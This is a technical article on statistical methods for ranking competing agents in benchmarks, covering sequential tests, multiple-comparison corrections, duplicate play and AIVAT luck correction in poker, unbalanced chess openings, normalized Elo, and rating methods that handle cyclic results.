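The saving in matches is smaller if the true difference in strength lies between the two hypotheses. If the first agent is 50 points stronger, the test in the example takes about 115 matches on average and sometimes more than 300. Many designers therefore limit the number of matches, but a low limit often ends the test before it reaches a decision.

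*Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) compared chess engines using a sequential test with hypotheses of −50 and +50 Elo points, 5% error rates and at most 30 games per pair. If there are no draws, one engine has to get 11 wins ahead to end the test. An engine that is 200 points stronger does so within 30 games almost nine times in ten, but one that is 50 points stronger does so only about one time in six. Thirty games are therefore usually enough to tell a strong engine from a weak one, but far too few to rank close competitors.

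Stockfish's developers use a more general version of the test that estimates unknown quantities, such as how often games end in draws, from the results. They also use a special formula to estimate the Elo difference after the test stops. The observed score alone would tend to exaggerate the difference, because a run of good luck makes the test stop earlier.

### Choosing the next match

If every pair plays equally often, most matches are wasted on pairs whose order is already clear. For example, with four agents rated 1600, 1590, 1400 and 1200, separating the top two takes about 9,500 matches, while the other five pairs need about 110 in total. If all six pairs played as often as the closest one, the tournament would take about 57,000 matches instead of 9,600. As with a ladder of reference players, a few matches for every pair are enough to show which pairs need more.

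*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) studies a general form of this problem. In every round, an algorithm chooses a task and two agents, observes a noisy score for each agent and updates its ranking. The error measure depends on how many top places matter. If only first place matters, it depends only on whether the algorithm has found the best agent. If all places matter, it counts how many pairs are in the wrong order. Averaging the error over all rounds rewards algorithms that find a good ranking early.

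In simulations with eight agents and 50 tasks, several algorithms identified the top three agents in the right order within 2,000 rounds. Choosing tasks at random and ranking agents by their average score worked very well when most tasks produced similar rankings. When rankings varied more across tasks, the best method drew most of its tasks from a small representative subset.

Data from 57 Atari games gave different results. Ranking by average score had an error of 0.242 for the top three, the worst of the 16 methods. Elo ratings had an error of 0.033. The best method was Soft Condorcet Optimization, with an error of 0.019. It searches for ratings that agree with as many of the pairwise results as possible.

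This is better evidence about how to turn results into a ranking than about how to choose matches, because most of the methods, including Elo and Soft Condorcet Optimization, chose tasks and agents at random. Atari games are also single-agent, so the scores did not depend on other players.

Adaptive schedules also complicate the analysis. A leader that plays mostly close rivals will have a lower win rate than one that plays the whole field, so the designer has to use ratings or weight each line-up as originally planned. Ordinary confidence intervals can also be misleading if early results decide which pairs play more. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* discloses that, in a check of the engines' strength, one pair played 400 games while the others played 200, because an earlier run had shown an unexpectedly small gap.

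### Overlapping confidence intervals

Leaderboards often show a confidence interval for each agent, and readers tend to assume that two agents are tied if their intervals overlap. This is wrong because the uncertainty of a difference is usually smaller than the two separate uncertainties added together. For independent scores with standard errors s₁ and s₂, the standard error of the difference is

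√(s₁² + s₂²)

Suppose one agent wins 56% of 1,000 matches against a pool of co-players, and another wins 50% of a separate 1,000. The difference of 6 points has a standard error of 2.2 points, and equal agents would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. This is true even though the agents' 95% intervals overlap, running from 52.9% to 59.1% and from 46.9% to 53.1%.

If the two standard errors are equal, the difference is significant once it exceeds 2.77 standard errors, but the intervals overlap until it exceeds 3.92. A reader who relies on overlap will therefore miss significant differences of between 2.77 and 3.92 standard errors. This matters most for close competitors, because the intervals of agents far apart in strength seldom overlap if the benchmark has a reasonable number of matches.

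Intervals that don't overlap indicate a significant difference for a single pair chosen in advance. The formula above fails when agents play each other or share the luck of the same matches, because their scores are then not independent. Bootstrapping whole matches gives an interval for the difference itself, which avoids both problems.

### The share of pairs separated

To summarise how well a benchmark separates agents, a designer can test every pair and report the share with a significant difference. In search engine research, this share is called "discriminative power". Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on Metric Stability*, credit the measure to a 2006 paper by Sakai. For a multi-agent benchmark, the share depends on the false-alarm rate and the number of matches, so a designer needs to report both alongside it.

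The scoring rule can affect how many pairs of competitors a benchmark tells apart. Sakai's 2007 comparison tested 15 search systems, which form 105 pairs, on the same 50 topics. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per pair, one scoring rule separated 68 pairs and another separated 49. Sakai included only one system per team because two systems from the same team might be almost identical.

A high share does not show that the benchmark measures the right thing. Webber and colleagues point out that a measure that ranked systems by their names would be highly discriminative. They also note that weak systems inflate the share, because almost all strong systems differ significantly from them. For example, a benchmark that plays 400 matches per pair among ten agents within 10 Elo points of one another will separate fewer than 10% of the pairs. Adding ten agents that are 400 points weaker, and just as close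 to one another, raises the share above 50%, although the benchmark is no better at separating close competitors.

As with FD and CD, designers should therefore report the share separately for small and large gaps. *Rank-Deviation Quality* (2026), a study of measures for search results, does something similar for 66 pairs of systems. It gives each measure's power for hard, typical and easy pairs with 100 queries, and the number of queries a typical pair needs for 80% power. But it defines hard pairs as those for which the measure itself has low power, so its figures don't show how large a gap in quality each measure can detect.

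Testing many pairs also calls for a correction. Ten identical agents form 45 pairs, and testing each pair at 5% produces two or three false differences on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of pairs. This is how it affects the expected share of pairs separated with 400 win-or-loss matches per pair:

| Elo gap | Without correction | With correction for 45 pairs |
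|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | under 1% |
| 25 | 30% | 3% |
| 50 | 82% | 34% |
| 100 | over 99% | 99% |

The correction hardly changes the number of matches needed to tell strong agents from weak ones, but it greatly increases the number needed to tell close competitors apart. For two agents 10 points apart, the correction raises the number from 9,500 to about 20,000.

Other corrections lose less power than Bonferroni. Holm's method applies the Bonferroni limit to the pair with the strongest evidence, then relaxes it slightly for each further pair and stops at the first pair that fails. Like Bonferroni, it keeps the chance of reporting even one false difference below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false differences among those reported. It suits a summary of the whole benchmark, while Holm's method is safer for claims about particular pairs, such as first and second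 place.

If all agents face the same line-ups, a designer can also use a randomised version of Tukey's test, which compares all pairs at once. The test repeatedly shuffles the agents' scores within each line-up and records the largest difference between any two agents' averages. An observed difference is significant if it exceeds 95% of these largest differences. *Meta-evaluation of Conversational Search Evaluation Metrics* (2021) explains the principle that if the largest difference is not significant, none of the smaller ones should be either. NTCIR, a Japanese project for evaluating search technology, considers this method more appropriate than testing every pair independently. In *Discpower*, a toolkit for the test, Sakai also recommends plotting the p-values of all pairs. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the agents are equal, so the plot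 shows which pairs barely pass or fail.

The choice of correction for multiple comparisons can change the result almost as much as the choice of scoring rule. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (Diaz, 2026) compared measures on agent benchmarks ranging from programming to text adventures. Success rates separated 58% of the pairs of agents with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction and 45% with Holm's. A measure that also counts how early each agent makes progress separated 78% and 62%, respectively. The success rate lost most of its power on tasks where nearly all agents failed or nearly all succeeded.

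Diaz also compared pairs of runs from the same model as if they came from different models. After correction, no measure showed a significant difference for any pair. Designers of multi-agent benchmarks can run the same check by entering an agent twice under different names. If the analysis often finds a significant difference between the two copies, its error rates are wrong, perhaps because it counts players instead of matches.

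## Getting more information from each match

Playing more matches is the obvious way to separate close competitors, but it is often cheaper to learn more from each one. The quantity to improve is the standardized gap, which is the difference between two agents' mean scores divided by the standard deviation of a single match. If two agents play each other and the designer records each result as one agent's score minus the other's, the sample-size formula for 80% power becomes:

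n = (2.80 / standardized gap)²

Doubling the gap cuts the number of matches needed to a quarter. A designer can widen the gap by removing noise or by making the better agent's advantage have a larger effect on the result. Swapping seats takes almost no extra work, but correcting for luck requires a good program for the game, and changing the starting positions can change what the benchmark measures.

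### Playing the same match twice

Suppose agent A is worth 1 point more per game than agent B in a two-player card game. The first seat is worth 3 points, and each deal favours one seat or the other. The agents play every deal twice, swapping seats so that each gets the cards the other had. These are A's winning margins:

| Deal | A in first seat | A in second seat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours first seat by 10 | +14 | −12 | +1 |
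| Favours second seat by 6 | −2 | +4 | +1 |
| Favours first seat by 2 | +6 | −4 | +1 |

If A had played only in the first seat, its lead would appear to be 6 points. In the paired games, the seat and the deal help A once and hurt it once, so only the difference in skill remains. Swapping seats but dealing new cards would remove the seat advantage but not the luck of the deal.

Real games also have luck that does not repeat when a deal is replayed. Let V be the variance of a single game and ρ the correlation between A's two results on the same deal. The average of the pair has variance V(1 + ρ)/2, compared with V/2 for two games with separate deals. If the standard deviation is 10 points for luck from the deal and 5 for all other luck, V is 125 and ρ is −0.8, so the designer needs only a fifth as many games. The analyst again has to count each pair as one observation, because counting the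 two games separately would make the confidence interval about 2.2 times too wide.

The same idea works when two agents play a common co-player instead of each other. If both face the same deals, maps or random seeds from the same seat, luck moves their scores in the same direction. The variance of the difference is then 2V(1 − ρ), where V is the variance of each agent's score and ρ is the correlation between the two agents' scores. Agents must not remember the first game when the same setup is replayed, and the software should generate random numbers separately for each kind of event, so that one extra dice roll doesn't change every later card.

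*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used duplicate play for ten language models in two-player Texas hold'em. Each pair of models played 20,000 hands in independent runs of 100, and each shuffled sequence of decks was used in two runs, with seats and cards swapped. This cancels only part of the luck of the deal, because the models act differently and soon reach different situations with the same cards. The researchers resampled whole runs to compute confidence intervals. Resampling the two runs of each sequence together should make the intervals narrower.

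Games with many roles are harder to balance. *Game Arena* also includes eight-player Werewolf, which has 840 possible role assignments. When one model played every role under the standard rules, the village side won 73% of games, an advantage of about 176 Elo points. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues changed the rules until the village's win rate fell to 57%, an advantage of about 47 points. They then assigned roles at random over about 31,500 games and estimated each model's contribution in each role. This gave tighter confidence intervals than ordinary Elo ratings, which mix a model's skill with the luck of which roles it was assigned.

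### Correcting for luck

Even after a fair deal, a lucky card can decide a hand of poker. In 2015 four professionals played 80,000 hands against the program Claudico and won by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand). Professionals consider that margin huge, yet the result was barely statistically significant. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) cites this match as an example of the problem its method is meant to solve.

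AIVAT starts from an estimate of how much each situation is worth to a player. After every random event, it adds this correction to the result:

correction = average estimate over all possible outcomes − estimate for the actual outcome

For example, suppose an agent is equally likely to get a good hand, with which it wins 12 chips on average, or a bad hand, with which it loses 8. Its true average is +2. If the estimates are +10 for a good hand and −10 for a bad one, the corrected results are 12 − 10 = 2 and −8 + 10 = 2, which removes the luck of the deal. With poorer estimates of +4 and −4, the corrected results are 8 and −4, which vary more but still average 2. The correction averages zero whatever the estimates are, as long as the probabilities are right, so poorer estimates increase the number of hands needed but don't favour any agent.

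Burch and colleagues extended this in two ways with a method called AIVAT. If the evaluator knows the probabilities with which one player chooses its actions, AIVAT corrects for those choices too. It also replaces the cards that player held with an average over all the cards the player could have held, given how it played. The evaluator doesn't need to know the opponent's strategy. In a million hands of no-limit Texas hold'em between two programs, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 69%, from 26.0 to 8.1 chips per hand, so a tenth as many hands gave the same precision. Earlier methods that could not correct for ordinary betting choices reduced it by 39%.

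The gain depends on the estimates. In Leduc hold'em, a tiny version of poker, estimates from nearly perfect play removed 99.8% of the standard deviation when both players followed the strategy behind those estimates. Against a player that called or raised at random, the reduction was 48% to 75%, depending on whose strategies the evaluator knew. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) lists tests of the poker programs DeepStack and Pluribus among the landmark uses of these methods.

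Language models rarely reveal the probabilities behind their actions, but a benchmark can use an opponent that does. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), each model played 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a superhuman poker program. In raw chips, GPT-5.4 won 29.1 big blinds per 100 hands. Averaging over the hands its opponent could have held reduced this to 5.5. Subtracting 9.6 for lucky cards and 13.8 for opponent choices that happened to favor the model left a loss of 17.8. The same corrections turned Claude Opus 4.6's win of 20.9 into a loss of 20.4. Without them, both models would have seemed to beat a far stronger program.

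Later estimates of the reduction in hands needed to evaluate language models are larger than the original factor of ten. *PokerSkill* (2026) estimates that GTO Wizard's version reduces variance by a factor of about 30, so 5,000 corrected hands are as precise as about 150,000 raw ones. At $70 to $300 per 1,000 hands, the raw hands would cost $10,500 to $45,000 for each agent. Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, found a median reduction by a factor of 54 across 15 agent configurations and 71,439 hands.

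A reduction in variance does not always shorten a test by the same factor. Li and colleagues stopped each test once they knew the agent's average to within one big blind per hand. Using an error guarantee that holds only approximately, for large samples, raw results needed a median of 74 times as many hands as corrected ones. Using a method designed to be exact at any sample size, they needed only 1.37 times as many. The exact method has to allow for the largest possible result, B, and after t hands its margin of error cannot be smaller than

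4 × B × ln(2/α) / t

where α is the error rate. If B is 200 big blinds and α is 5%, reaching the target takes at least 2,950 hands, however little the results vary. But one big blind per hand is 100 per 100 hands, which is a very coarse target. This minimum margin shrinks in proportion to the number of hands and the error from noise only with its square root, so at finer targets luck correction should save much more, even with the exact method.

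Close competitors are still expensive to tell apart. In Provost and colleagues' results, the best model, GPT-5.3, lost 16.0 big blinds per 100 hands, 1.8 fewer than GPT-5.4, with standard errors of 3.0 for GPT-5.3 and 3.7 for GPT-5.4. (The standard errors come from the detailed results because the main list gives some models a standard error and others a margin about twice as large.) If the true gap is 1.8, detecting it with 80% power would take about 280,000 corrected hands per model. Playing 5,000 hands with GPT-5.4 cost $1,915, so 280,000 would cost more than $100,000 for that model alone.

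A more precise result also may not hold against other opponents. Against GTO Wizard AI, Grok 4 lost 60 big blinds per 100 hands and Gemini 3 Pro lost 30. In *Game Arena*, where the models played each other, Grok 4 won 27 per 100 hands and Gemini 3 Pro lost 15. Both gaps are too large to be luck. The stack sizes and instructions differed, but the change of opponents probably explains much of the reversal. Grok 4's high average came from large wins over weak models, and a nearly perfect opponent offers few chances for such wins.

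### Chess engines that always draw

Draws are the main problem in top-level computer chess. According to the FAQ on Stockfish's official wiki, top engines of similar strength draw almost every game from balanced openings, especially with plenty of thinking time. In the forum thread *Testing depend largely on good Openings* (2022), Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helped develop the engine Komodo, pointed out that the top five engines on one rating list were within four Elo points of each other.

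Testers responded by starting games from openings that clearly favour one side, usually White, and playing each opening twice with colours reversed. The best openings lie on the border between a win and a draw. A slightly stronger engine will then sometimes win with White and draw with Black, scoring 1.5 out of 2. If the opening is too balanced, both games end in draws, and if it is too unbalanced, White wins both. Either way, the pair ends 1–1 and doesn't show which engine is better.

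An invented example shows why the pairs matter so much. From balanced openings, the stronger of two engines wins 1.2% of games, loses 0.8% and draws the rest. From unbalanced openings, White wins 52% of games when the stronger engine has White and 48% when the weaker one does, and the rest are draws. For 80% power, the designer needs these numbers:

| Openings and analysis | Elo difference | Games needed |
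|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1.4 | 9,800 |
| Unbalanced, single games | 7 | 9,800 |
| Unbalanced, pairs | 7 | 4,900 |

The unbalanced openings make the Elo difference five times as large, but they also add variation, because the result depends heavily on who has White. Only the analysis by pairs removes that variation and shortens the test.

Stefan Pohl, who runs an engine rating list, built the best-known collection of such openings, Unbalanced Human Openings (UHO), from human games. In a thread started by Matovic (2024), *Balanced opening lines or advantageous opening lines?*, Pohl describes sets in which White's advantage ranges from 0.85 to 1.29 pawns. Testers choose the set that gives them 45% to 60% draws. On Stockfish's current scale, an advantage of one pawn means a 50% chance of winning, so these sets lie close to the border.

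Kaufman (2023), in *Stockfish 16 vs Stockfish 15.1*, compared the two versions in thousand-game matches. Stockfish 16 led by 45 Elo points with UHO openings and by 11.5 with a standard set. In *Strategies for Testing with UHO Openings and Bullet Time Controls* (2025), forum members noted that Stockfish 17.1 led its rival Torch by 54 points on Pohl's rating list and by 14 on one with more balanced openings. But the lists also differed in their versions of Torch, hardware and rating software, so Kaufman's comparison is better evidence about the effect of the openings.

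### Normalized Elo

A larger Elo difference does not by itself mean a shorter test, as the invented example shows. The mathematician Michel Van den Bergh therefore proposed normalized Elo, which is the standardized gap on a scale that resembles ordinary Elo:

normalized Elo = 347.4 × (average score − 0.5) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation per game, which testers calculate from pairs of games if they play in pairs. The constant 800/ln 10 makes normalized and ordinary Elo agree for small differences in games without draws. Laskos notes in *Problem with Normalized ELO for large ELO span* that the number of games needed is inversely proportional to the square of normalized Elo. For 80% power, it is about (973 / normalized Elo)².

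Stockfish's FAQ gives the example of 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, which is a convincing victory but only about 60 ordinary Elo points. In normalized Elo it is 139 points, because with so many draws, chance affects the score less. An engine that scored the same 58.5% without any draws would lead by 60 points on both scales, and confirming its lead would take more than five times as many games.

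The same calculation can be applied to Kaufman's figures by supposing that 90% of the games with the standard openings were draws, and 50% of the games with UHO openings. The ordinary Elo difference is almost four times as large with UHO openings, but the normalized difference is only about 1.8 times as large if games are counted singly. Telling the engines apart would still take only about a third as many games with UHO openings, and analysing the games in pairs would probably reduce the number further.

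Stockfish's developers set the limits of their sequential tests in normalized Elo, so the expected length of a test does not depend on the draw rate or the openings. To compare sets of openings, their *Fishtest faq* recommends playing the current version against itself with 30% more thinking time for one side, for example over 60,000 games, and choosing the set that gives the highest normalized Elo. It reports that unbalanced openings are "definitely better" by this test. An older version of Stockfish would be a misleading opponent, since developers accepted the later changes partly because they did well with the openings then in use.

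Designers of any benchmark can use this procedure to compare scoring rules, maps or time limits. If the options differ in match length, the total playing time a test needs is proportional to match length divided by the square of normalized Elo. Doubling the thinking time therefore shortens the test only if it raises normalized Elo by more than 41%.

Normalized Elo is less suitable for a leaderboard because its rating gaps are not additive. Laskos points out that in a consistent rating scheme, the gap between the first and third of three engines should equal the sum of the gaps between neighbours. Under the ordinary Elo formula without draws, two gaps of 200 points add up to 400. In normalized Elo, the same neighbours are 211 points apart, but the gap between the first and third engines is 494 points rather than 422.

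### Do unbalanced openings measure the same skill?

In the thread *Ways to avoid "Draw Death" in Computer Chess*, the programmer H. G. Muller objected that balanced and unbalanced chess "are different tasks", so the best engine for one need not be the best for the other. An engine that rarely errs in quiet positions could have little advantage in games that start with one side close to losing. Similarly, Stockfish's developers acknowledge that changes that pass tests with one set of openings tend to gain less with another.

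Pohl (2025) replied to the charge of distortion by splitting the results of 16 engines into games played as White, which starts with the advantage, and games played as Black. The top ten engines kept the same order in both halves, and only a few closely matched engines further down changed places. This shows that engines good at using an advantage are also good at defending against one. The split does not answer Muller, because neither half contains balanced games.

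Kaufman called the objection that unbalanced openings are artificial "a valid argument", but replied that balanced ones leave too little room to measure further progress. TCEC, an online championship for engines, argues that a champion should handle many kinds of opening, not only those it would choose. Both are good reasons to use unbalanced openings, but the results still don't measure ordinary chess. In the 2024 thread, Peter Berger suggested letting top engines choose their own openings but testing them against weaker opponents that they can sometimes beat. This keeps the task the same but requires finding opponents of the right strength.

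The objection about Elo figures is harder to dispute, and Kaufman agreed with it, writing that Elo gains now mean something only "with the details specified". The same improvement can produce a gain of 45 points with one set of openings and 11.5 with another. Designers should therefore publish the starting positions with the ratings and never combine ratings from different sets.

Some of the positions are also too one-sided. In *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, PavelChess played Stockfish against a copy with half its search budget, using 500 openings from a set based on Pohl's idea. The stronger side won 416 games, lost 122 and drew 462. PavelChess concluded that about a quarter of the openings were so unbalanced that the worse side would lose even with double the search budget. Stockfish's developers saw no urgent need for a change and suggested testing an improved set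 by the usual procedure. Testing is sensible because removing the unbalanced openings helps only if the remaining ones give a higher normalized Elo.

### Which methods to use

Every benchmark should balance the seats, because a seat advantage like the one in Werewolf under the standard rules can outweigh even a fairly large difference in strength. Shared deals and seeds are worth using wherever the software allows them, since they require no extra play and the analyst only has to keep the paired matches together.

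Luck correction can sharpen any comparison in a game of chance, but telling strong agents from weak ones seldom requires it. Judging by the confidence intervals in *Game Arena*, about 2,000 hands per model would be enough to separate GPT-5.2, which won 47 big blinds per 100 hands, from GPT-5 mini, which lost 95. Separating o3 from Grok 4, which were only 2.6 big blinds per 100 hands apart, would take more than 11 million hands per model. The correction is therefore worth building when close competitors play a game that involves a lot of luck and each match is expensive. The designer has to fix the value estimates in advance or update them only from earlier hands, as Li and colleagues do, because adjusting them after seeing the results can create false differences.

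Unbalanced starting positions help only to separate close competitors that would otherwise nearly always draw. They can make large differences look smaller. If the side with the advantage never loses, even a perfect engine can score at most 1.5 out of 2 per pair of games, which limits the measured gap to about 190 Elo points. A participant in *Repeating games with switched colors reduces Elo error* (2020) gave the example of Stockfish drawing a pair with the much weaker engine Crafty because the opening decided both games. Balanced positions are better for a field of mixed strength, and the designer can keep the unbalanced ones for a final among the leaders.

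## When agents differ but cannot be ranked

Suppose agent A wins 70% of its matches against B, B wins 70% against C, and C wins 70% against A. After 200 matches per pair, each result is more than five standard errors from 50%, so luck is an implausible explanation. The benchmark has separated every pair, but it can't rank the three agents, because any ranking would put at least one agent above another that beats it.

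Elo ratings cannot represent such a cycle. If all pairs play equally often, the ratings settle where each agent's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, as Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues showed in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018). Each of the three agents wins half its matches, so all three get the same rating, and the formula predicts an even match for every pair, no matter how many matches they play.

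### Strict and partial grading

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo define two properties that measure how often agents can be put in order. Both take three evaluated agents at a time and let them meet in pairs in two chosen slots, with the same co-players in any other slots. Strict total grading gives the three agents a 1 if there is some order X, Y, Z in which

score(X) < score(Y), score(Y) < score(Z) and score(X) < score(Z)

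where each inequality compares the two agents' scores when they meet. Otherwise it gives a 0. Partial grading is the same with ≤ in place of <, so it accepts ties. The final values are weighted averages over line-ups, groups of three agents and pairs of slots.

A cycle gets 0 for both strict and partial grading. Three identical agents get 0 for strict grading but 1 for partial grading, so the two properties together distinguish a cycle from a three-way tie, which CD alone cannot do.

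In a two-player game where the seats make no difference, three agents can be weakly ordered whenever at least one pair ties, because the tied pair can be placed in either order. Partial grading therefore falls below 1 only when some triples form complete cycles, and 1 minus its value is the share of triples that do. The difference between partial and strict grading is the share of triples with at least one tie.

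In matching pennies and the prisoner's dilemma, strict and partial grading can both range from 0 to 1. The evaluated agents fill both slots in these games, so choosing better co-players cannot help. In the predator-prey game, strict grading ranges from 0 to 1/2 and partial grading from 1/2 to 1.

Ties between teammates explain these limits. The game has one prey and three predators, which makes 12 ordered pairs of slots. Six of them pair two predators, who share a reward and therefore always tie. These six pairs count as 0 for strict grading and 1 for partial grading, whichever agents play. The other six pair the prey with a predator, and there the agents may form a perfect order or a cycle. Half of the maximum partial grading value therefore comes from the way the game scores teams, though Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo take the high values as a sign that the game is good for grading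 agents. If the pairs of teammates are left out, both properties run from 0 to 1 again.

Under these definitions, an advantage that comes from an agent's slot can also count as an order among the agents. One proof uses three agents that all hunt as predators and all get themselves caught as prey, so the predator wins any match between two of them. When the definition puts the lower-listed agent in the prey's slot, all six possible orders of the three agents count as strict, and the game gets a strict grading of 1/4, even though the agents' results are identical. A designer can avoid this by having each pair play again with the slots swapped and averaging the two results before looking for an order.

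### Splitting the payoff table

Grading counts cycles but doesn't show how strong they are. Balduzzi and colleagues measure their strength by splitting the table of results into a part that ratings can express and a remainder. On the Elo scale, the calculation has three steps:

1. Convert each win rate p into a gap in Elo points, 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)).
2. Give each agent a rating equal to its average gap over all agents, counting a gap of zero against itself.
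3. Subtract the difference between two agents' ratings from their measured gap. What remains is the cyclic part.

For example, suppose A beats B by 100 points, B beats C by 100, and C beats A by 40. The ratings are +20 for A, 0 for B and −20 for C:

| Pair | Win rate of the first agent | Measured gap | Rating difference | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 64% | +100 | +20 | +80 |
| B and C | 64% | +100 | +20 | +80 |
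| A and C | 44% | −40 | +40 | −80 |

The ratings put A first and C last, and they predict that A will win 56% of its matches against C, but C actually wins 56% of them. The ratings cannot show this because each agent's cyclic parts add up to zero. For example, A gains 80 points against B and loses 80 against C.

The ratings put a pair in the right order whenever the rating difference is larger than the cyclic part, so a cyclic part that reverses the order of close competitors hardly matters between agents with very different ratings. If A's rating were 400 points above C's, a cyclic part of −80 would reduce the measured gap to 320, and A would still win 86% of the time.

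The cyclic part can be large even when there are no cycles. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 200 points. The order is clear, but under Elo, gaps add up, so A should beat C by 400. The split gives ratings of +133, 0 and −133, and a cyclic part of 67 points in each pair. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) prove in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* that Elo fails to recover the transitive part of some simple games that have no cycles. A large cyclic part therefore shows that Elo describes the results badly, but a designer has to look at the individual pairs to find out whether a cycle is the reason.

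Balduzzi and colleagues also extended Elo to predict results in cyclic games. Their method, multidimensional Elo, gives each agent a rating r and at least one pair of extra numbers, x and y. In the simplest version, the predicted gap between agents i and j is

r_i − r_j + x_i × y_j − y_i × x_j

If x and y are plotted as map coordinates, three agents at the corners of a triangle around the centre form a cycle. The researchers tested the method on eight Go programs, including three that earlier work had found to beat each other in a cycle. These three were a version of AlphaGo with a value network, which estimates who is winning, a version with a policy network, which suggests moves, and an older program called Zen.

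| Match | Actual win rate of the first program | Elo's prediction | Multidimensional Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network and policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy network and Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen and value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three matches, while the extended method gets all three right. The extended method still doesn't rank the agents, because its extra numbers describe who beats whom and have no best value.

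### Where cycles occur

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that the games people play for enjoyment are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents strength, and the width at each height represents the number of styles that counter one another there. The top is widest in the middle, so most cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, should occur among agents of similar, middling strength. It narrows towards the upper end because the best agents have fewer weaknesses for a particular style to exploit, and towards the lower end because there are few ways to lose to everyone.

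To test this, they sorted agents into levels using Nash clustering. The method first finds a Nash equilibrium, which here means a mix of agents that no single agent beats on average. If one agent beats all the others, the mix consists of that agent alone. In rock-paper-scissors, it contains all three moves in equal shares. The agents in the mix form the top level. The method then removes them and repeats the process until no agents remain. A large level contains many agents that counter one another.

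Czarnecki and colleagues applied the method to nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Go on a tiny board and StarCraft II. For most games, they generated about 1,000 agents by running standard search programs with different depths and random seeds. Some of these programs tried to lose. The levels were largest in the middle and shrank towards both ends.

Some games invented for research did not have this shape. In Blotto, the levels kept growing towards the top because a player must mix more and more plans to stay unpredictable. The leaders in such a game, like the top three in the NeurIPS competition's Colonel Blotto contest, are therefore the agents most likely to form a cycle.

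The theoretical part of the paper proves only that long cycles exist. In Go, for example, two programs could use their first moves to identify themselves by placing stones on their own halves of the board, then look up in a table which of them should win and play accordingly. Since each side has about 2^1000 possible signals, a suitable table produces a cycle of at least that length. Nobody would enter such programs in a benchmark, so the proof is little evidence of how often real agents form cycles.

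The evidence from sampled agents is more relevant, but it depends on how the researchers chose the agents, and they say their procedure may not cover the possible strategies evenly. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in more than 10,000 online human games of xiangqi (Chinese chess), with the strongest cycles in the middle of the rating range. Luck may account for some of these cycles, since it produces false ones most easily among players of similar strength. All this work concerns two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so it is weak evidence about negotiation or team games.

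If the hypothesis holds for a game, a benchmark can reliably rank agents that are far apart in strength even when close competitors have no order. Suppose a fourth agent, D, joins the opening example and loses 90% of its matches against each of A, B and C. Of the four possible triples, only A, B and C form a cycle, so strict and partial grading are both 0.75. The matches can establish with confidence that D is the weakest, but no number of them will show which of the other three is best.

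A lopsided result between two agents is not enough to put them on different levels. The policy-network AlphaGo won every recorded match against Zen, but both programs belong to the same cycle, which can be seen only from their results against other agents.

### Four rating methods on one table

Game theorists have developed rating methods that account for cycles. The four-agent example is small enough to compare these methods with Elo, or with the Bradley–Terry model, which fits Elo's formula to all results at once.

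Balduzzi and colleagues introduced Nash averaging, which rates each agent by its average gap against the Nash equilibrium mix of agents. If several mixes qualify, it uses the most evenly spread one. Here the mix is one third each of A, B and C.

*α-Rank* (2019) rates agents using a model of evolution. In the version for games like this one, everyone in a population uses the same agent until a randomly chosen challenger appears. The parameter α controls how reliably the better agent wins. When α is very large, a challenger takes over whenever it beats the current agent, however narrowly, and fails whenever it loses. If the two are equal, it takes over with probability 1/m, where m is the population size. An agent's rating is the long-run share of time that the population uses it.

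In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) rate each agent by how much a player would gain on average by always entering that agent instead of following a probability distribution over all possible matches. The distribution specifies how often each combination of agents plays. They choose the distribution that makes the largest gain as small as possible, fix the ratings of the agents with that gain, and repeat the step for the rest. Ratings are never above zero. In two-player zero-sum games, they equal the Nash averaging ratings up to a constant.

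The table shows the ratings before and after someone enters an exact copy of C. All ratings are in Elo points, and the Elo ratings are relative to C.

| Method | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, copy of C, D |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0, 0, 0, −382 | −32, +32, 0, 0, −383 |
| Nash averaging | 0, 0, 0, −382 | 0, 0, 0, 0, −382 |
| α-Rank | 33%, 33%, 33%, 0% | 20%, 40%, 20%, 20%, 0% |
| Deviation ratings | 0, 0, 0, −382 | 0, 0, 0, 0, −382 |

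All four methods agree at first. Adding a copy of C provides no new information about the agents, but it puts B 64 points ahead of A under Elo, because B beats C and A loses to C. Elo therefore gives B a 59% chance of beating A, although A wins 70% of their matches. α-Rank also puts B first, since challengers that beat A now turn up twice as often. Nash averaging and deviation ratings don't change, because the equilibrium divides C's share between the two copies.

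The distortion grows with the strength of the cycle. In an example by Balduzzi and colleagues, each agent beats the next 99% of the time. If ratings are simple averages of the gaps, adding a copy of one agent raises one agent's rating by 200 points and lowers another's by the same amount. A developer could exploit this by entering several copies of an agent that its own agent beats. Near-copies can also enter by accident, for example when a company submits several versions of one model.

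Ignoring copies is sometimes wrong. If half the opponents that users meet are of type C and the rest are split equally between A and B, B is the best choice and wins 55% of its matches. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that Nash averaging takes the choice of weights away from the user. It protects a ranking against accidental duplicates, but a designer who knows which opponents the agents will face should use that knowledge to set the weights instead.

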